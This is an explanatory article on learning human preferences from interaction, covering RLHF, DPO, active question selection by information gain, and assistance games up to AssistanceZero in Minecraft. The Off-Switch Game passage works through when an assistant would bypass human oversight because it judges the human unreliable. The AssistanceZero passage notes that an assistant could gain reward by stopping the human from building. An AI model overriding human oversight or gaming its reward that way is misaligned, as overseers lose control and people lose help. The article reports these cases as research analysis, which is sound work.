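# Learning human preferences from interaction: methods, identifiability and open questions

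## What it means to learn preferences from interaction

Learning human preferences from interaction is an approach in artificial intelligence in which a system infers what a person wants while questioning, helping or talking with them. The more common practice is to gather people's judgements beforehand and fit the system to them. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, those judgements come mostly from paid annotators, who read a prompt and two candidate answers and mark the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract as six weeks of deliveries in weekly batches, and puts the price of a smaller contract at around $500,000. The annotators usually have no connection with the people who will later use the model.

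An assistant that handles one person's travel, shopping and letters for months has to learn from how that person responds, rather than from tidy paired comparisons. It books a 6 a.m. flight, and the person grumbles and rebooks. It drafts a letter, and the person deletes the second paragraph. It asks whether the hotel should be quiet or near the station, and the person answers, "depends how long the meeting runs". Its developers have to turn these responses into an estimate of what the person wants, while the assistant keeps acting.

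A preference here is how a person ranks outcomes or responses. Clicks, edits and complaints are evidence about that ranking, but they can be misleading. For example, a tired annotator may click on the answer they rank lower. A static preference dataset is a fixed collection of comparisons gathered before training, whereas interaction data is evidence that arises as a person and a system respond to each other.

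### Rewards, policies and choices

Researchers usually represent preferences as numbers. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for those the person prefers. A policy is the rule a system or person uses to choose an action in each situation.

The standard model that combines the two is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it by six components: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, the probabilities of the starting states, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. For the travel assistant, the state is the current calendar and bookings, an action is buying a ticket or asking a question, and the reward is how well the result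 suits the traveller. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

In a video game the designer can supply the reward function, because the game keeps score. For a household robot or a car in city traffic, two examples that Kaufmann and colleagues give, it is hard to see what anyone would write down. So the reward has to come from people's choices, and that takes a human model, meaning an assumption that links what people prefer to what they say and do. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B, then

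P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

When two options have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will choose either one. If one option's reward is higher by 1, the chance of choosing it is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare this scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates how likely one is to beat the other. They also add a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because real raters sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, while the original formula predicts almost no mistakes when one option is much better.

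Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula to improve a chatbot from comparisons between answers. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers first train a language model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask annotators to choose the better answer in each pair, and fit a reward model, a network whose scores make those choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on. The same paper introduces direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. It shows that an answer's reward equals a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term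 that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is the answer's probability under the best policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The prompt term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can train the language model directly by raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. In their standard form, both methods rely on a static dataset, which *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) describes as common in RLHF for language models.

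### The interaction loop

Learning from interaction replaces the single pass through a dataset with a cycle. The system acts or asks a question, the person responds, and the system updates its estimate of what the person wants before acting again. By then, the person may want something slightly different.

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, illustrate the cycle with a household assistant and a user named Kate. On the first day the assistant has no record of her tastes, so it asks which drink she prefers, and she says Coke. On the second day it brings Coke, but Kate is sleepy and explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but she now prefers coffee. After each exchange the assistant rewrites a stored note about her. Formally, Kate has a hidden preference state in each round, which the assistant estimates.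 The assistant incurs one unit of error whenever its action differs from the one that best fits her true preferences, and it aims to keep the total error small. The researchers tested the method on simulated users, so their results are evidence about the design of the loop and much weaker evidence about how real people behave in it.

Learning preferences from interaction differs from learning from a static dataset because the system's own behaviour selects the data, people's responses depend on context, and the preferences being measured can change.

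People can only react to the options a system shows them. A travel assistant that always books aisle seats will collect evidence mainly about aisle seats. Christiano and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained agents to play the video game Pong, some on comparisons gathered throughout training and others on comparisons gathered only at the start. Agents trained only on the early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Those comparisons came from clumsy play, so the fitted reward captured only part of what the game rewards, and maximising that part produced the odd behaviour. Human error played no role, because the researchers generated the comparisons in that test from the game's true score. A static dataset also reflects the behaviour of whatever system produced its options, but that selection happens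 once, whereas in interaction every action affects the next piece of evidence.

Context matters in annotation too, but most of it is recorded in the prompt. In a conversation, the meaning of a response depends on everything that came before. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of the messages, users tried a request again and gave some feedback on the previous answer. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%. These messages averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests. A message such as "Could you provide more details?" is useless as evidence without the answer it followed. The same person may also want different things in different settings. Jin and colleagues found users who liked step-by-step reasoning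 in mathematics and quick takeaways in everyday advice. Some context never enters the record. For example, Kate's assistant had no note that sleepiness mattered until she mentioned it.

Preferences can change, but a static dataset records each judgement only as it stood when someone made it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing methods model a person with one unchanging reward function. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Later she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. An estimate fitted to her earlier preferences doesn't fit her later ones, and which request the assistant should obey is a separate question. The assistant may also have contributed to the change.

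Asking more questions beforehand does not fully solve the problem of changing preferences. Liang and colleagues' assistant asks when it finds a gap in its notes, but a clear answer that has gone out of date does not prompt a question. Suppose the person's preferences switch at most K times over T rounds, and every round looks unambiguous to the assistant. Liang and colleagues argue that an assistant that never uses corrections will make mistakes in proportion to T, however few the switches, while one that updates after the first mistake following each switch will make mistakes in proportion to K. With 1,000 rounds and three switches, that is roughly hundreds of mistakes versus three. The argument assumes that the correction reveals the right action and that the person takes the trouble to give it, but real users often accept a mistake without correcting it.

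### Fresh comparisons are not a relationship

Researchers use the word "online" in two different senses, which causes confusion. In one common sense, it means that developers keep collecting new comparisons of the current model's outputs during training. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses an existing preference dataset, from online RLHF, in which the algorithm can query annotators during learning and adaptively select what to show them.

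Anthropic's researchers tried an early form of this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of examples of very good answers. So they used their best current model to generate new pairs of answers, had crowdworkers compare them, mixed the results with the old data, retrained, and repeated. To check that the gain did not come just from having more data, they trained two models with identical settings on datasets of equal size. One dataset held about 44,000 of the original comparisons, while the other held about 15,000 of those, with the rest from improved versions of the model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

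More recently, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reported that an online method with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline RLHF with 200,000. The thousandfold gain it also reports for a million labels is an extrapolation. The method combines several changes, including deliberately choosing informative comparisons, so the tenfold saving can't all be credited to fresh data. Fresh data is also not always better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) tests two rounds of DPO training with every ordering of "on-policy" answers, which the model in training writes itself, and "off-policy" answers, which come from elsewhere. Which kind worked better varied from model to model. Off-policy answers were more effective at an early stage of preference training, and on-policy answers were more effective later.

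All of this concerns getting better data from a pool of raters. The method works the same whether or not the crowdworker who compares two answers in week four is the one who did so in week one. Much the same is true when a chatbot shows a passing user two answers and asks which is better. Lambert notes that companies may use such choices to train later models or only to evaluate current ones.

Learning preferences can also mean learning within a continuing relationship, where it matters who is answering. Kate's corrections change what the assistant does for Kate. Liang and colleagues leave the underlying language model unchanged and store each user's learned preferences in a separate memory. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) goes further and retrains a personal agent while its owner uses it, drawing on repeated questions, corrections and explicit feedback. Both methods depend on one person's responses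 over time. If that person's tastes are unusual, comparisons from strangers can't replace those responses, no matter how many there are.

Some work falls between the two. Jin and colleagues train on old logs of real users' conversations and condition the model on a summary of each user's history, which resembles learning from a relationship. They kept the users' messages but had another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewrite the assistant's side, so users' complaints now follow answers those users never saw. Interaction data that is stored and trained on later is a static dataset, though a richer one than a list of rankings.

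### What more data cannot fix

A preference is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would leave only one possible answer, and partially identifiable if several answers would still fit equally well. For example, a colleague who takes the stairs every morning may enjoy the exercise or dislike the lift, and we could not tell which even after watching her take the stairs for a thousand more mornings.

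A few careless clicks can distort an estimate based on ten comparisons, but they have little effect on one based on ten thousand. More data can't, however, distinguish between two reward functions that predict exactly the same choices, because each choice supports both equally. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this ambiguity remains "even in the infinite-data limit". In the Bradley–Terry formula, for example, adding 5 to the rewards of both answers leaves the difference between them at 1, so the predicted probability of choosing A is still 73%. Comparisons between those two answers therefore can't show whether the person found both excellent or both poor, no matter how many are collected.

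This is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues stress that ambiguity matters only if the remaining candidates lead to different results in the intended use. The missing 5 points make no difference when choosing the better of two answers to one prompt. But they could change a judgment about whether the person was better served on Monday's question than on Tuesday's, because the unknown amount may differ from prompt to prompt.

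Breaking a tie requires a different kind of evidence or an extra assumption about the person. For example, one could ask the colleague why she takes the stairs. A system that keeps interacting with a person can act to produce the missing evidence, unlike one that learns from a static dataset. But it also faces ties that don't arise in a single snapshot. Suppose that on the third day Kate says only that she would like a coffee. Her taste may have changed for good, or she may always want coffee on days like that one, and her three orders are consistent with both explanations. The assistant can bring the coffee and see what she orders on later mornings, or it can ask her.

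## How a system chooses which question to ask

An assistant that decides to ask Kate about her coffee still has to choose the question. Questions take up people's time, and many reveal little. For example, almost everyone would say yes to "Would you like a better hotel?" In active preference learning, a family of methods, the system picks each question based on how much the answer is likely to reveal. It assigns a probability to each of a range of possible reward functions for the person. It then scores candidate questions, asks the one with the highest score, updates the probabilities with the answer, and repeats. It stops when even the best remaining question would not be worth the person's time.

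### What a question is worth

The usual score is expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. It measures uncertainty as entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a toss that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47, and a certain outcome has 0. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the gain from a question Q about an unknown reward function ω in two equivalent ways:

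Gain(Q) = H(ω) − average of H(ω | answer)
= H(answer) − average of H(answer | ω).

The first line is the reduction in uncertainty about the person, averaged over the answers they might give. The second line is usually easier to compute. It takes the unpredictability of the answer and subtracts the part that would remain even if the system knew the person's reward function exactly. That part is large when the options are so alike that the person picks almost at random. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the system can't predict.

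Suppose a travel assistant thinks a user is equally likely to care more about quiet or more about being near the station. It could ask her to choose between a silent hotel twenty minutes away and a noisy one beside the platforms. If her choice would match her real preference 90% of the time, her answer has 1 bit of uncertainty beforehand, of which 0.47 bits is noise in her choice. The question would therefore provide 0.53 bits of information about her preference on average. If the assistant instead offered two hotels that barely differ, and her choice would match her preference only 60% of the time, the question would provide 0.03 bits. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the two reliabilities correspond to reward gaps of about 2.2 and 0.4.

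The assistant asks the first question, and Maya picks the silent hotel. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's old probability by the chance of that answer if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. "Quiet" gets 0.5 × 0.9 and "station" gets 0.5 × 0.1, so the probability of "quiet" rises to 90%. A second, equally reliable answer in favor of "quiet" raises it to 98.8%.

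Each answer leaves the assistant less to learn, so the first question was worth 0.53 bits, the second 0.21, and a third would be worth 0.03. Bıyık and colleagues score each question by its information gain minus a penalty, such as one for the time it takes to answer, and prove that the system should stop once the best available score falls below zero. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.1 bits per question, the assistant stops after two. Someone has to decide how many bits Maya's time is worth. Assistance games, the subject of the next section, avoid this difficulty by valuing questions and actions in the same unit.

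The proof also assumes that earlier answers never make a later one more informative, but sometimes they do. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) tested a disease-identification task in which some context reveals nothing by itself but makes later questions useful. A model trained to look two steps ahead learned to ask for the context and did much better than one trained to look a single step ahead. The benefit of looking further ahead was smaller in ordinary guessing games.

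Suppose Maya's preference flips after her two answers because she has started travelling with heavy luggage. Her next two answers both favour the station, which cancels the earlier pair and returns the assistant to its initial 50%. The assistant treats all four answers as evidence about one fixed reward function, so the old ones count as much as the new ones. If she had given ten consistent answers before the change, it would take ten contrary ones to get back to 50%.

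The stopping rule makes this worse. At 98.8% confidence, another question scores too low to be worth asking, so the assistant stops asking and never gets the contrary answers. One fix is to include the possibility of change in the calculation. If the assistant assumed a 5% chance that Maya's preference flips between questions, the same two contrary answers would leave it 86% confident that she now prefers the station. The drawback is that its confidence also fades when her preference hasn't changed.

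### From robots to open questions

Much of the early work came from robotics. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm for learning how people want a machine such as a self-driving car to move. Sadigh and colleagues point out that people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or steer a robot arm with many joints, and just as hard to score each movement numerically, but easier to compare two movements. The algorithm chose comparisons to remove as much "volume" as possible from the space of candidate reward functions. In a driving domain, it found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose or construct their questions.

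Bıyık and colleagues later identified a flaw in volume removal, which gives the highest possible score to a question with identical options. Every hypothesis predicts a 50% chance of either answer to such a question, so any answer halves the weight of every hypothesis. The rule counts this as removing half the volume, although the relative weights of the hypotheses haven't changed. The method had worked in practice because the search usually settled on other questions, but it could still select a question that few people could answer, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Expected information gain gives a question with identical options a score of zero.

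They compared the two rules with 15 people in driving and ball-tossing simulations and 12 people watching a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulations they preferred the resulting behaviour. The samples were small. The reward was also a weighted sum of features the researchers had picked, so participants could not express preferences about anything else.

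Information gain is also not always the right target. An assistant that only books hotels, for example, does not need a precise estimate of how Maya feels about trams. *APReL* (2021), a software library for these methods, includes a rule from Wilde, Kulić and Smith that selects questions to find the best behaviour instead of the full reward function.

With language models, designers no longer need a fixed list of features. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) tested models that asked users free-form questions, or generated borderline cases for them to judge, and then predicted their decisions. Maya could answer that she wants a quiet hotel before a presentation and one near the station otherwise. Comparing two hotels would not have revealed that condition.

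A prompted language model doesn't keep explicit probabilities, though, and *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) found that keeping them helps. A Bayesian model predicted people's preferences better than a prompted language model did from the same questions. Pairwise questions chosen because their answers were uncertain also worked better than those the language model chose. When a language model made the predictions, open-ended questions far outperformed pairwise ones. The Bayesian model couldn't use free-text answers, but it still predicted preferences better from pairwise questions than the language model did from open-ended ones.

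*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. At each turn, a language model proposes hypotheses about the user, rejects any that conflict with earlier answers, and drafts multiple-choice questions. It then estimates how a person who fits each hypothesis would answer each question, and the system asks the question with the highest expected information gain. If the goal is to learn someone's taste in films, asking about their favourite ice cream scores zero because the answer, though hard to predict, is unrelated to that taste.

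In the game 20 Questions, this raised the success rate of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 45% to 93% on animals and from 34% to 64% on everyday things, compared with prompting it to ask good questions. Without the step that rejects inconsistent hypotheses, success on animals fell to 25%, because the model kept considering animals that earlier answers had ruled out. Choudhury and colleagues also tried the method on 200 simulated film-watchers, with five questions each. Its recommendations were rated higher than those from prompting, while a version that looked only for unpredictable answers brought no improvement. The model that played each film-watcher also rated the recommendations, so this is weak evidence about real audiences.

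Kriz and colleagues saw much smaller gains from the same method. On a small Gemma model, it improved only modestly on the model's ordinary reasoning, and in some categories it did worse than the model without reasoning. They suspect that the model estimated the likely answers poorly. Size alone can't explain the weak result, because the small Llama-3.1-8B went from 8% to 63% on animals in Choudhury and colleagues' tests. The method is also slow, taking about 40 minutes per game.

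### Training models to ask

Training can move most of that calculation out of the conversation. Kriz and colleagues used GPT-5 to estimate the likely answers to a question for each of 200 animals, and rewarded their model for reasoning that led to questions with a high expected gain. The trained model played a game in 39 seconds and outperformed the slower method on most categories. They trained another version to guess diseases and tested it in simulated consultations. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties outside its training, but with only 92 cases the error ranges overlap. In both tasks, the right answer exists before the model asks anything, which isn't always true of preferences.

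Other researchers reward the result of the whole conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard RLHF discourages questions because it scores one reply at a time, and a clarifying question looks less helpful than an answer. For each candidate reply, the researchers simulated the next few turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The reward combined task success with a judge model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer replies that led to better conversations.

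In simulation, the trained model's accuracy on mathematics problems was 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for a version prompted to ask questions, and its pass rate on coding problems was 13%, compared with 11%. Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with the original model, the prompted version or the trained model. Compared with the original, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. People took longest with the prompted version, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

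Learning when not to ask is harder. Wu and colleagues tested their model on clear and ambiguous questions that it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If asking an unnecessary question is as bad as failing to ask a needed one, the training helps only when more than about a third of requests are ambiguous.

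The training method also affects how well a model asks questions. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's score on writing tasks from 0.50 to 0.65, but training it to imitate synthetic conversations lowered the score to 0.46. *SpeakRL* (2025), which rewards models for both the timing and the content of their questions, reports an 80% higher success rate than its base model and about 5% higher than Claude Sonnet 4.0. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question individually for drawing out the missing fact and adds a bonus for asking at the right time. It scores the questions with a frozen copy of a model, because scores from the model in training would drift as it changed.

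A good question doesn't help if the model fails to use the reply. In one set of results from *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a model chose correctly between asking and answering 93% of the time but got the final answer right only 35% of the time. On ambiguous questions, the figures were 72% and 16%.

### When the preference moves during questioning

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested what happens when a person's preferences change during questioning. Their motivating example is a choice between two patients who need the same kidney. Each simulated person gave every feature of a case, such as years on the waiting list, a weight between −1 and 1, and chose the case with the higher weighted total. The system asked up to 50 questions, and the person's weights changed once during the questioning.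 They compared random questions with two active methods, and the better of the two was a Bayesian method based on information gain. The table compares that method with random questions after the change.

| Change in the person's weights | Five features | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the most important feature | Ahead within about 10 questions if the change came early | Level or behind after a later change |
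| Keeps one feature, picked at random | Recovers well from an early change, after a sharper drop | Recovers much more slowly |
| Goes from one feature to all of them | Often ahead | Often level or behind |
| Switches to entirely new weights | Ahead within about 20 questions | Level or behind |

Active questioning kept its advantage over random questions when changes in preference came early, left part of the old preference intact, or involved few features. It lost that advantage when someone weighing ten features changed their mind after 20 or 30 questions. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on earlier answers. Those answers shape both the estimate and the choice of later questions, so the system keeps asking about distinctions that mattered under the old preference. Random questions are inefficient but avoid this bias because they don't depend on earlier answers.

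Ordinary mistakes did less damage. When noise affected only the final choice, the Bayesian method still beat random questions at high noise levels. When the weights varied from question to question, its advantage almost vanished. The advantage also shrank when the system had the wrong kind of model, for example when the person used if-then rules and the system fitted weighted sums, because no question can lead a system to a preference that its hypotheses leave out. Kriz and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model only on mammals and then had it guess animals in general. The model had earned no reward in training for asking "Is it a mammal?", since the answer was always yes, and it did badly on other animals.

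Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring a person's first few answers or giving older ones less weight. Both remedies require some advance idea of how the person is likely to change. The simulated people are also simpler than real ones, although the paper cites field data in which participants' weights varied between sessions.

### When the question shapes the answer

A more serious objection to active questioning is that the questions themselves may change real people's preferences, whereas the simulated people changed at a set point whatever the system asked. Keswani and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people facing unfamiliar choices develop their preferences while choosing, which psychologists call preference construction. Their first answers may therefore not match their later ones. If Maya has never thought about hotel noise, "Would you walk ten minutes for a quiet night?"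 and "Would you put up with noise to save a ten-minute walk?" may lead her to opposite choices about the same trade-off, which would be a framing effect. There would be an order effect if an earlier question about sleep made her favour quiet in every later one.

Either effect would make this calculation unreliable. Bayes' rule, as used here, gives the same result whatever order the answers come in and counts each answer as new evidence. But if Maya picks the silent hotel a second time only to be consistent, her second answer adds nothing, and the assistant should stay at 90% instead of moving to 98.8%. Choosing questions by expected information gain doesn't prevent this error, because it favours questions that people answer firmly, whether the question uncovers a view Maya already had or makes her form one on the spot.

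Most of the experiments above could not have detected this. Choudhury and colleagues gave each simulated film-watcher a fixed profile and showed it one question at a time, without the earlier ones, so order effects were impossible. Bıyık and colleagues worked with real people but began by asking them to rank the features, to encourage consistent preferences. That was reasonable for comparing two ways of choosing questions, but we learn less from it about people who haven't made up their minds.

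One reply is that many preferences exist before the assistant asks about them. Someone who can't sleep through noise will say so however the assistant words the question. Keswani and colleagues accept that assuming stable preferences is appropriate in some domains. They also note that people's broad values tend to be steadier than the way people apply them, which is a reason to ask Maya which hotel she wants and also why she chose the silent one.

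Another reply is that people sometimes want help forming a view. A participant in Wu and colleagues' study praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of." That is a benefit, but the assistant also chose which things to raise. If it asks a writer about tone and never about length, the writer will probably form firmer opinions about tone.

A more practical approach is to ask again in different words or a different order. If Maya's answers agree, the wording probably didn't produce them. If they conflict, the assistant has learned that her preference is unsettled, which averaging the two answers would hide. But once the assistant is 98.8% sure, the standard score for a reworded repeat is 0.03 bits, the same as for asking her to choose between two nearly identical hotels, so the score gives the assistant no reason to check.

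## Assistance games: acting while unsure of the person's goal

Expected information gain doesn't measure how much an answer would improve the outcome. A question about noise scores the same number of bits whether Maya is booking one night or a month. An assistance game is a model in which a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. The model scores both questions and bookings by how well things turn out for Maya, which puts them on the same scale.

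The usual definition comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). It takes the Markov decision process, with its states s and discount factor γ, and changes three things:

- there are two sets of actions, one for the human (a_H) and one for the assistant or robot (a_R), and the next state depends on both
- a set of possible reward parameters θ stands for whatever the assistant might not know about the person's wishes, and the game begins by drawing one of them at random along with the starting state
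- the reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), depends on θ as well as on the state and both actions

At the start, the person sees θ, while the assistant knows only how probable each value is. In every round both see the state, both act, and each sees what the other did. They try to maximise the same quantity:

J = expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward in the first round, R₂ in the second, and so on. The assistant's score is Maya's reward, but it has to act without seeing that score.

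Because the person is also a player in the game, her best move may be to teach the robot what she values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that sees two paperclips will conclude that she clearly prefers them and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, worth 1, the robot will conclude that she has little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method of inferring rewards by watching someone act, does not account for such teaching, because it assumes that people do whatever would be best if no robot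 were there.

Solving the whole game means finding a policy for both players, but a developer controls only the assistant. Developers therefore fix a human model, π_H(a_H | s, θ), which gives the probability of each human action given the observed state s and the person's goal θ. This makes the person part of the assistant's environment and turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the full state. Here the full state is s together with θ, and the assistant sees only s. The assistant uses the human model to update its belief about θ by Bayes' rule after each human action, so if the model is wrong, every later belief is wrong too.

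Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. This makes the problem exponentially easier than general two-player problems with private information, though it remains hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation needed by another exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. This made it possible to solve larger games, in which the human taught the robot and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

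### When to ask, wait or act

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that Maya wants the quiet hotel and a 40% chance that she wants the one near the station. The right booking is worth +1, the wrong one is worth −1, and asking her a question subtracts 0.1 because it tries her patience. Booking the quiet hotel now has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the assistant asks first and she answers correctly, it will book the right hotel, which is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it should ask. If the probability that she wants the quiet hotel is p, booking it now is worth 2p − 1, which reaches 0.9 when p is 95%. Above 95%, the assistant should book without asking.

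The threshold moves with the stakes, the price of a question and the quality of the answers:

| Situation | Book now | Ask once, then book | Asking pays until belief reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.2 | 0.9 | 95% |
| The wrong hotel costs 10 instead of 1 | −3.4 | 0.9 | 99.1% |
| A question costs 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Maya's answer is right 90% of the time | 0.2 | 0.7 | 85% |

The same calculation can favour waiting for the human. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once and bypass human oversight, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. With the 60/40 belief, acting is worth 0.2 and switching off is worth 0. If Maya always allows the right booking and stops the wrong one, waiting for her is worth 0.6. If she makes the wrong call with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 − e, which is better than acting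 as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. An assistant that is 95% sure gets 0.9 from acting and 0.95 − e from waiting, so it will bypass her if it thinks she errs more than 5% of the time. Whether it defers depends on how unsure it is of her goal and how reliable it thinks her judgement is, and it could be wrong about both.

The assistant can also book first and let Maya complain. Suppose a complaint reduces the reward by 0.2 and leads to the right booking. Acting first is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, slightly more than asking. If she lets half the mistakes stand, that value drops to 0.56. Even if she always complains, acting first stops being the better choice once a complaint reduces the reward by more than 0.25. No one has to program separate rules for asking, waiting and learning from complaints, because each is the action with the highest expected reward in some situation.

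### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft houses

For years researchers solved only small versions of these games, with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. The blueprint is θ, and there are more than 10^400 possible ones. Whenever either player places or removes a block, both receive +1 if the action is correct and −1 if it is incorrect.

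Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly according to the rewards it earned in trial runs. PPO failed because the rewards were so noisy. The rewards included the effects of the human's moves, which the assistant influences only indirectly, and a sensible guess about the house could still lose a point. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that it could then earn more reward by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

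AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the algorithm that mastered chess and Go using tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Tree search requires a way to determine the state and reward that follow each move. The rules of chess determine both, but in Minecraft the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network to predict, from the history of play, the human's next action and the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house. The network also suggests promising moves and estimates how well the rest of the game will go.

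In each simulation, the search picks an assistant move that looks valuable or that it has rarely tried, draws a human move from the predictions, and computes the resulting state. It then averages the reward over the possible blueprints. If there is a 60% chance that a stone block belongs in a gap, placing it has an expected reward of 0.2, as with Maya's booking. The search continues until it reaches a new position, adds the network's estimate of the remaining reward, and credits the total to the moves that led there. Afterwards, the researchers train the network to predict the moves the search favoured, the human's actual actions and the true blueprint, which they know.

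They tested each assistant with a simulated player on 1,000 episodes, using houses that weren't in the training set:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the extra computing during play doesn't explain the gap.

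How well an assistant worked depended heavily on the simulated player it was trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight human models and compared them with people, who completed 42% of a house in five minutes. In the same time, models trained only to maximise reward completed 96% or more. Models that imitated recordings of five people completed 13% to 18%, because their small errors accumulated. Models that combined imitation with search completed 40% to 44%. These models also produced the assistants that worked best with other human models, while those trained only for reward produced the worst.

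Sixteen people then built the same house several times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others. The study did not include a comparison with full RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to apply to single block placements. Every participant also had a blueprint on the screen. The study is good evidence that an assistant can infer a precise goal from someone's actions, but few people have such a precise goal when they are planning something like a holiday.

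### People who are still finding out what they like

Kate may not know whether she prefers the new café to her usual one until she has drunk several cups from each. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this case. Its title refers to the "multi-armed bandit", a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, the person asks for one of several options, the assistant chooses that option or another, and the person experiences the result. The assistant sees what she asks for but never how much she enjoyed the result.

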